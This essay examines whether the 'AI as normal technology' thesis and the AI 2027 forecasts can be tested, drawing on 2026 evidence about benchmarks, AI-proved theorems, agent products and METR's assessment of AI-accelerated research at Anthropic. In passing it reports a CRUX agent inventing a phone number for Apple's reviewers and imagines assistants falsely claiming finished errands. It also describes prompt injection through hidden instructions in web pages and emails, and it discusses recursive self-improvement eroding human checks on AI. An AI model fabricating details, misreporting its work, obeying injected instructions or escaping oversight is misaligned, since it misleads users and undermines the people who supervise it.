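The joint statement grew out of the July 2025 CSET workshop, where Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini failed to find a strong disagreement about the next few years.

The closed-door workshop, on using AI to automate AI research, included people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the failure. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off. Both groups held assumptions that let them treat contrary evidence as temporary.

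Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would catch up once the tools improved. Likewise, when AI takes over more research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can say that these were the easy ones, because they had clear instructions and measures of success.

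Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why early results can fit both views. If AI does a share *p* of research work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% and five times as fast at 80%. Suppose, for illustration, that one person thinks AI will never do more than 80% of the work and another thinks it will eventually do all of it. They predict the same speed-up until AI reaches 80%. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagram of this pattern from a post by Kapoor.

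In the joint statement, the two camps also agreed it was possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every ability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including difficult ones named after AGI. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had begun to saturate most major benchmarks by April 2026.

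Both camps had said in a joint statement that they expected saturation, so neither can use it as evidence against the other. Without that statement, each might have claimed that saturation surprised the other.

The two sides disagree about what a high benchmark score means. Benchmark tasks must be precise enough for a computer to grade, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train AI on such tasks. Most solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a collection of real programming problems, would not satisfy the people who maintain the software. The forecasters also see a gap between scores and usefulness, but a smaller one. They regard some benchmarks, including one that tests AI research, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating that research.

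This suggests that a better test than saturation is how soon maintainers accept AI's solutions once it scores near the maximum on SWE-Bench. If they soon accepted nearly all of them, the gap would be closing much as the forecasters expect. If they were still rejecting most of them several years later, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about this benchmark.

### Shared expectations for 2029

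Both camps expected that early 2029 would look ordinary and that AI would still "not be able to independently discover new science". By late 2026, the expectation about science already looked wrong.

In October, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) described how OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical findings within a few months, including many proofs that had eluded the best mathematicians for decades or even centuries. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said, "They have annihilated my field of research." *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) noted that by December, AI had also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

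The joint statement made no exception for mathematics, so adding one to save the expectation after AI had solved the problems would be a clear case of moving the target. The argument for an exception would be that mathematics isn't science, because a proof can be checked without a laboratory, whereas a new drug needs years of trials. This distinction matters to Narayanan, who argued in July that AI is much better at tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

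The word "independently" is a better defense. People chose most of the famous problems long ago, and finding a question worth asking takes scientific judgment. Credit is also disputed. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) recounts that in September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough on the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluid flow, and accused OpenAI of misconduct. The next day, OpenAI announced that an internal model had obtained a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

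Even if Buckmaster is right, that affects only one of hundreds of results. AI found the proofs, which meets the ordinary meaning of "discover". So the expectation failed more than two years early, at least for mathematics.

The failure does not clearly favor either camp, because both signed the same sentence. It could still be weak evidence for the forecasters if they had thought such discoveries more likely than Narayanan and Kapoor did. For example, if the forecasters had given them a 30% chance and the proponents 10%, the proofs would favor the forecasters by 3 to 1. Neither camp published a number, so nobody can calculate the actual ratio.

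Narayanan is more open to being proved wrong because of a claim he made on his own. In the July keynote, he said language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great Eureka moments in which scientists connect seemingly unrelated fields. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas and described his ideas about AI creativity as hypotheses. The autumn's proofs are a much harder test of those hypotheses than anything he had seen in July, and mathematicians can check them for such connections.

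Both camps seem to have underestimated AI on a second point. In the joint statement, they wrote that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. But in May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents could work almost autonomously for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. They wrote this in a newsletter post, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, which criticized Google's account of how its agents had built the system.

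The joint statement's flight-booking example is of limited use as a test. None of the statement's authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as reliably as a travel agent. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but wouldn't send someone to London by accident or lie about having made the booking. Not being surprised by failure is different from predicting it, so reliable booking in 2029 would not refute either camp.

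In a footnote to the joint statement, the two sides disagree about how soon developers will fix these flaws. The forecasters think it will plausibly happen within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. If AI became as reliable as a travel agent across everyday errands by 2030, that would surprise Narayanan and Kapoor but not the forecasters. This is one of the few near-term tests in the statement.

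### What Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra

Narayanan has named more conditions in conversation than in print with Kapoor. In an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he said the claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop was testable, though too imprecise for a question on Metaculus. He wanted to collect many indicators and use human judgment to decide which worldview fitted them better.

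Cotra pressed him for particular observations, and he agreed that several would matter. The table lists the main ones from Cotra and Narayanan.

| Observation | Can outsiders check it? | Deadline | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general personal assistant works out of the box | Yes | End of 2026 | Someone must judge whether it works well enough |
| An agent is reliable at shopping or planning a wedding, even if it is slow and expensive | Yes, with a trial | None | Few |
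| AI learns a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory | Only if its developer discloses how it learned | None | "Mostly" has no threshold |
| AI companies rapidly give AI authority over broad areas of their work | Only if they disclose it | None | "Broad" has no threshold |
| Better AI helps computer attackers more than defenders | Not without better measurements | None | It concerns safety, not the speed of economic change |

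None of these conditions would refute the whole thesis by itself. Narayanan said what would change his mind, but he described how much only in words, not numbers. Still, these conditions are more useful than the one about strong AGI, because most could be met well before AI transformed the economy.

### The personal assistant

Cotra asked Narayanan about "a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. It would send emails, book flights and work well enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan answered that this "would definitely be a big shift". He said about half a dozen barriers stood in the way, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection. In prompt injection, hidden instructions on a web page or in an email trick an AI system. If developers overcame all the barriers within one or two years, even for one application, he said it would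 "significantly change my evaluation".

The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and products that fit the description exist. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). In CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half.

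These products are general and inexpensive, so cost no longer appears to be a barrier. But Narayanan's condition depends on how well they work, which can't be judged from their features or the number of accounts. Many people open an account, try a product once and never return.

Past assistants are a reason for caution. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, traces the idea of a personal assistant from an old Apple concept video through Microsoft's Clippy and Cortana. He says such assistants could manage a demonstration or two but failed at almost everything else. He wrote on 1 September, just as the new agents were arriving, so this is evidence about earlier assistants.

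Narayanan's own measurements come closer. In the July keynote, he reported tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. To measure reliability, his team tested whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, detects when it has failed and avoids irreversible mistakes. He said that for now an agent could be general-purpose, fully automated or suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three. An assistant that spends its owner's money without asking comes close to needing all three.

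The difference between accuracy and reliability matters a great deal to users. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so people could learn what to use it for, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. Even 95% accuracy isn't very good if the failures are random. Someone who gave such an agent ten errands a week would find at least one mistake in about 40% of weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

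A fairly simple trial could show whether the new assistants meet the condition. Ordinary users would give one of them 300 varied errands and count the serious mistakes, such as booking a ticket to the wrong city or falsely reporting that it had finished a task. If it made none, its error rate would probably be below 1%, since an assistant that made serious mistakes on 1% of errands would have only about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without one. The trial would also have to include web pages and emails with hidden malicious instructions, because prompt injection was one of the barriers Narayanan named.

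Narayanan could also say whether he uses one of these assistants. Cotra asked partly about what he would want to use, so the condition is subjective, but he can easily resolve it. If he thinks the assistants fall short, he could name the errands they would have to manage.

### Slow agents, laboratories and company secrets

The condition with the fewest loopholes is an agent that is reliable but too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra imagined one that could shop or plan a wedding by checking everything three times. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a significant barrier for long. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. Anyone with enough money could run this experiment, and success would show that cost was the main obstacle to reliability.

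It would be harder to check whether AI had learned a skill mostly in the laboratory. Narayanan's examples were driving, planning a wedding and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Cotra pointed out that outsiders don't know what companies train their models on, so they can't tell whether a model has transferred its abilities to a new task or practiced that task in training. The mathematical proofs don't meet this condition either, because proving a theorem doesn't involve dealing with clients or traffic, and a failed attempt has few consequences.

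Cotra also asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the AI companies and finding that they were rapidly giving AI systems broad authority, including jobs at the level of a team leader, purchasing decisions and control over significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views. Cotra doubted that outsiders would get to see such information.

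The companies have since published some of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens its numbers as the checks take shape*). Leading research sounds a lot like the work of a team leader, although much depends on how Anthropic decided who was leading. OpenAI's figures are more mixed. Without help, its agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They also did well at checking training runs, but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). OpenAI said that people were still central to its work.

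The 2026 evidence comes closer to meeting this condition than any other except the personal assistant. However, Cotra's description was broader than research, and these figures don't cover purchasing or money. The lack of a threshold is also a problem, because if Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research next year, readers could disagree about whether that was broad authority or only authority over one department.

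The last condition in the table is about safety. Narayanan said he would accept that developers might need to slow down at some level of ability if better AI shifted the balance in computer security toward attackers. To measure this, he wanted something like the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked one another and defended themselves. The US defense research agency DARPA ended that competition in 2016. A single serious break-in would not be enough evidence, because it wouldn't show how many attacks AI had helped defenders stop.

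He was more guarded about biological weapons. Cotra asked whether he would support a pause if a randomized trial found that AI could already help high-school students make smallpox. He could see a case for some version of a pause if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability away from attackers. A pause would not do that if freely available models were nearly as good as the best ones. So the same finding might lead him to support a pause or to reject it as useless, depending on how good freely available models are, and the experimenters can control only the strength of the evidence.

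### The promised warning systems

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which then compared AI agents on benchmarks, into an early-warning system. It would identify when agents had become capable enough to have transformative effects in particular fields.

They described these levels of ability as "necessary but not always sufficient" for such effects. Crossing one would therefore not refute the thesis, which predicts a long delay between AI gaining an ability and the changes that follow. But it would provide a date from which to measure that delay. If agents crossed the level for, say, accounting in 2027 and most accounting firms had reorganized by 2029, the delay would have been far shorter than the thesis predicts. If little had changed by 2035, the thesis would have passed a difficult test.

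In April 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers launched CRUX, another project with the same aim, which gives agents long, messy tasks in the real world. In the first test, an agent built a simple app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two mistakes, one of which a person had to fix. At one point it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing and submitting the app and most of the rest on repeatedly checking its status. The researchers told Apple a month before they published, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way.

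This worked as an early warning, and it came from people who could have been tempted to play down what agents can do. A later CRUX test produced a result more favorable to the proponents. It gave agents a few thousand dollars and open-ended machine learning problems that human researchers had worked on but had not yet published their results for, so the agents could not look up the answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presented two such case studies. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026).

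Two cases are very few, and newer models might do better. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly through STABL, a nonprofit they announced in November 2026. One purpose is to get early warning of recursive self-improvement, which they have said would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

The CRUX researchers have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them co-wrote *AI 2027*. The joint statement had described a closer collaboration, already under way, on metrics that could show which of the two futures was coming, and it told readers to "stay tuned".

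The CSET report, which Larsen co-wrote, was published two months later and suggests measurements that could help build such metrics. It recommends tracking how much computing power companies devote to experiments designed by AI, how often people have to step in, and how far companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they release. The indicator that bears directly on the dispute is whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, that supports the view that people will remain central to AI research, and if they stop, that supports the forecasters.

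Toner and colleagues warn that nearly all this information depends on companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures. Better disclosure would help, but the two camps would also have to decide beforehand what they would conclude from the information. Kapoor and Narayanan could start with their next test by saying how much sooner they would expect AI to transform the economy if reviewers accepted the agents' papers.

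## Has the thesis changed as AI has advanced?

Narayanan and Kapoor have returned to recursive self-improvement several times since April 2025, while AI has improved enormously. If they have been moving the target, their statements about self-improvement should show it, because the forecasters' scenario depends most on it.

Their April 2025 essay hardly mentioned it, which surprised Alexander, and they later conceded that they could have been more explicit. They have since said much more. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly quoted Narayanan on the subject in 2025, and Narayanan posted a long Substack note about it in late September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research it had automated. The table compares these remarks with the essay, the guide and the keynote.

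| Date | Source | Position on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute | AI's effects will be slow however fast its methods improve, and there will be no "fast takeoff" |
| 2025 | Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly | Self-improvement would not be "an exception to these patterns" |
| September 2025 | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* | The thesis holds "even in the face of" self-improvement, but a footnote grants that it is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved |
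| July 2026 | *What will be left for us to work on?* | The framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as through self-improvement |
| September 2026 | Note by Narayanan | Full self-improvement could upset human control of AI, but would not necessarily lead to superintelligence |

The guide is consistent, because Narayanan and Kapoor could expect their thesis to survive AI self-improvement and still be less sure of it in that case. They also wrote the footnote early, and they were not reacting to awkward evidence, since Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research as late as February 2026.

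The keynote is harder to reconcile with what O'Reilly quoted. In 2025 Narayanan did not expect self-improvement to be an exception to the way technologies usually spread, but in July 2026 he gave it as his example of a possible exception.

The change of wording affects what the thesis rules out. If AI systems started to improve themselves and transformed the economy two years later, the April 2025 version would be false. But someone who had said the framework was correct unless there was a discontinuity could point out that one had occurred.

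Narayanan took some of this back in the same talk. He argued that no milestone in a laboratory "will suddenly put us all out of work", and he titled one part "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". Mass unemployment soon after recursive self-improvement would therefore still prove him wrong. But he no longer clearly rules out fast, less drastic changes, such as a tripling of productivity growth while most people keep their jobs.

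His September note is closer to the 2025 position on the economy. He repeated that the bottlenecks are external, and predicted no discontinuity even if AI did 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. In his view, people can hand work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task. That leaves people with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize, so they would still limit the pace.

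Narayanan has moved further on human control. The April 2025 essay held that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies, and the guide added that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In the September 2026 note, he wrote that the balance between people and AI "can break" at full self-improvement, and suggested that regulating this would be better than setting limits based on computing power. Such a rule may not count as drastic, since no company has yet done what it would forbid. But his confidence about control now depends on AI companies leaving people enough opportunities to check the process, which the companies in *AI 2027* stop doing.

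Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to think self-improvement is closer than they once did. In September 2025 they said the AI community was "nowhere close" to it, and that they kept finding more unsolved research problems in the way. By July 2026 Narayanan thought people should take it seriously. That September he set aside his own team's findings about AI's weak creativity and judgment, because developers might overcome those limits in the near future. He still did not think Anthropic's chart implied that superintelligence was anywhere close. People can reasonably change their minds in public about how near something is without moving the target.

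Narayanan then discussed the thesis with the journalist Ezra Klein in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2026), a podcast episode dated 9 October. The episode's introduction described his case in the same terms as before, saying that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies that people have a road map for dealing with it. The title also fits his argument that the limits on AI lie outside the technology. The introduction doesn't mention the exception he made for self-improvement in July, but a short introduction is unlikely to include it, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had dropped it.

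### A retreat or an admission?

A critic can reasonably call the keynote's exception a retreat, because it removes the case that the forecasters care about most. The remaining claim is that AI will be normal until something abnormal happens. That would be close to the truism Casper complained about, since the forecasters already accept that AI will be normal before strong AGI.

The exception also means that Narayanan and Kapoor would deserve much less credit if AI systems took over AI research and the economy still changed slowly. The April 2025 version would have passed a very hard test in that case, but a version with an exception for self-improvement predicts no particular result.

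A defender can reply that the exception makes the thesis easier to refute. As the argument about slow effects stood in April 2025, no development at the invention stage could count against it. The footnote and the keynote both name a laboratory development that would count against it. People could observe that development before the economy changed, so it would give more warning than the concession about strong AGI.

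It is unclear how much self-improvement would count against the thesis, because the footnote includes no estimate. For example, suppose someone is 70% confident in the thesis, and thinks self-improvement by 2030 has a probability of 10% if the thesis is right and 60% if it is wrong. If self-improvement arrived by then, their confidence should fall to (0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 28%. If they had put the first probability at 40%, their confidence should fall only to about 61%. Narayanan and Kapoor have not said whether 10% or 40% is closer to their view.

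Both readings fit the words "unless and until". Lakatos's test of whether a revision leads to successful new predictions is a better way to choose between them than arguing about what Narayanan meant.

His September note contains predictions that the forecasters would reject. He expects no "phase change" as AI takes over more of the research tasks at Anthropic. He bases this on what has happened in software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since reached that point, he says, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He adds that it is unclear whether users are any better off.

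Narayanan also points to what he and Kapoor call the production-progress paradox. Individual researchers have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI may make this worse, because researchers who use the same few models will tend to have the same ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research, so the effect is a possible mechanism more than a firm prediction.

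Suppose Anthropic handed nearly all its research tasks to AI, and its progress then leveled off because people could not keep up with the work between tasks. That result would justify Narayanan's revision, because the forecasters expect the opposite. If progress instead kept accelerating, and a defender's only response was that this must be the discontinuity Narayanan had mentioned, the revision would only have protected the thesis from contrary evidence.

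### How much has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

Narayanan's note came about six weeks before the most detailed outside evidence on this question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

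METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

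The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on choices made in the analysis. METR tried other reasonable choices and got anything from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

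Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no faster progress before or after it. He thinks Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't test those models and have to trust the scores.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 without AI, so AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast.

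### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the evidence could help other companies speed up their research. METR added that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

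The redactions cover METR's evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration and its analysis of bottlenecks, and the dispute about the thesis depends on both. METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers cannot see why it thinks so. This finding would not refute Narayanan even if all the evidence were public, because his main bottlenecks are outside AI companies. But it is relevant to his prediction that people doing the work between tasks will hold research back.

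Some readers also doubt METR's independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic and METR as close to the industry it monitors. METR says it took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits from looking as if it is speeding up. These concerns are a good reason to want the redacted evidence published, but they give little reason to think METR made up its estimate, especially since METR pointed out the weaknesses itself.

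### Is this recursive self-improvement?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." OpenAI has also said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today.

The pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026) uses a looser definition in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* and argues that a crude form of it has already started. AI companies improve their models by having them practice on simulated jobs, such as a corporate buyout with documents and spreadsheets, and AI agents now help build and run these simulations. Better agents therefore help produce better agents, with people involved at many points. On this account, self-improvement may have no clear starting date, and people may instead contribute gradually less to it.

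The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is more useful because it has a number. It is met when AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra now works at METR, but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. The main estimate is 1.9, very close to the threshold of 2, but it is too uncertain to tell whether Anthropic has met it.

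METR also suspects that Anthropic has been slow to recognize a related warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

Cotra argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress is more dramatic than it sounds. AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use computing power more efficiently. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, since 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

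Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter about equally, so doubling the work by itself speeds up discovery only by the square root of 2. To make methods improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to multiply researchers' work by the squares of those numbers, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

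This calculation supports both sides. If Cotra is right, AI has multiplied researchers' work tenfold in a field with few regulations and eager users, but progress has only doubled. Narayanan expects bottlenecks to have this effect. Still, progress did double, and Cotra thinks the gains could compound because each improvement in AI would speed up the search for the next one. She warns in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year".

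A single doubling can't show whether the gains compound, because a one-time boost from AI could also have doubled Anthropic's speed. If progress in late 2027 is still about twice as fast as before October 2025, the gain will look like a one-time boost. If it is four or five times as fast, a feedback loop will be the obvious explanation. Even a steady pace would be some evidence that AI kept getting more useful to researchers, if Cotra is right that discoveries are becoming harder.

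### What METR's findings do to Narayanan's answer

In his September note, Narayanan argued that people were conflating several different things. A company can delegate tasks to AI without automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress is also not the same as recursive self-improvement, which need not lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI's abilities rapidly grow far beyond people's.

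These distinctions are sound, but METR's findings weaken the comparison with software engineering. Narayanan argued that companies there produced more code without clear benefits to anyone. METR measured how good Anthropic's models were, not how much code its researchers produced, and found faster improvement. At Anthropic, delegating work to AI does seem to have sped up progress.

Narayanan could answer that benchmark scores are not true progress either. The production-progress paradox implies that people recognize true progress only in retrospect, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which he expects AI to do well. When he, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research problems, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But if even a doubling of measured progress is not evidence of true progress, he would need to say what measurement would be.

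### Someone who did change his mind

Before the autumn of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

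Patel's reasons included METR's report, the growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, and the growing use of AI agents at OpenAI. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much they gain from it.

Patel's main argument was about mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had observed that AI was starting to automate proofs, but that there was very little evidence that it could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He thinks AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method works, and can find out by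 trying it.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Its central idea, attention, was already in use, and an AI researcher he knows believes someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. If much of AI research is combining existing ideas and testing them persistently, AI could do it without being especially good at asking new questions. This is plausible, but one example chosen in hindsight can't show how common such discoveries are. Testing a method for training a large model also costs far more than checking a proof.

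Patel's change of mind is not independent confirmation of the forecasters' view, because Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped research and write Patel's essay. Mowshowitz is unimpressed because he thinks the AI companies had been saying much the same thing as METR's report all along, so anyone who changed their view a lot because of the report must have been wrong beforehand.

But Patel treated news about AI's abilities as evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor had told readers of the guide not to do. That advice became hard to defend two months later, when they made their concession about strong AGI. Given that concession, any news that makes strong AGI within a decade more likely also makes the thesis more likely to fail. If a breakthrough raised the chance of strong AGI by 2035 from 10% to 30%, someone who accepted the concession could no longer be 80% confident in the thesis.

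Narayanan and Kapoor could avoid this conclusion by arguing that laboratory breakthroughs do not make strong AGI more likely, because strong AGI requires long contact with the real world. That is a reasonable response to most product announcements. It is a much less convincing response to evidence that AI is speeding up AI research in general, since faster research could also produce systems that need less contact with the real world to learn.

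### What would count as a discontinuity?

The keynote's exception depends on the word "discontinuity", which Narayanan described only as something that leads to "future impacts looking very different from past impacts", without giving a size or speed. If people can recognize a discontinuity only by its unusual effects, the claim that AI's effects will otherwise follow the usual pattern becomes circular, because any departure from that pattern would count as a discontinuity.

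In mathematics, a discontinuity is a jump, and a curve can keep getting steeper without one. METR found a change in slope, and the forecasters expect very fast but continuous progress. On this strict reading, everything in *AI 2027* could happen without a discontinuity. The exception would then not apply, and the scenario, if it happened, would plainly refute the thesis.

In everyday speech, however, people might call a tenfold acceleration over two years a discontinuity. The exception would then cover the forecasters' scenario, and a defender could say that Narayanan had allowed for it. The thesis is easier to falsify under the strict meaning than the everyday one, so the meaning should be settled before any such acceleration happens.

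A numerical threshold would settle whether a discontinuity has occurred. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that one has occurred if, over 12 months, AI capabilities across all leading developers improve at least four times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and an outside evaluator with full access attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Neither camp has proposed this threshold. Anthropic's current acceleration would not meet it, because METR found a pace there of about half what the threshold requires. The threshold covers all leading developers because METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

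Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to say what they would conclude if the threshold were crossed. They might accept that their framework no longer applied, which would warn governments before the economy changed. Or they might stand by their original claim and predict that the effects would still take decades, and the next few years would then be a hard test of that claim. Kapoor's nonprofit, STABL, will need a similar threshold anyway to give early warning of self-improvement.

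## Does the same charge apply to the forecasters?

Before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained in the introduction to *AI 2027* that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and said they had tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They publish dates and probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly do not. But the forecasters have changed those dates several times, so a critic could accuse them of moving the target instead.

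### Dates that moved both ways

Between April and November 2025, the forecasters pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years. In Asterisk, they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their model. In 2026 they moved the dates earlier.

Some of the 2026 forecasts are for milestones short of strong AGI. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

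| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2035 (Lifland) and 2033 (Larsen) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
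| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | The authors give 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the later ones from the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The newest dates make the forecasts much easier to refute. An ordinary economy in 2029 would be strong evidence against them, but would have been only weak evidence against the forecasters' 2025 medians.

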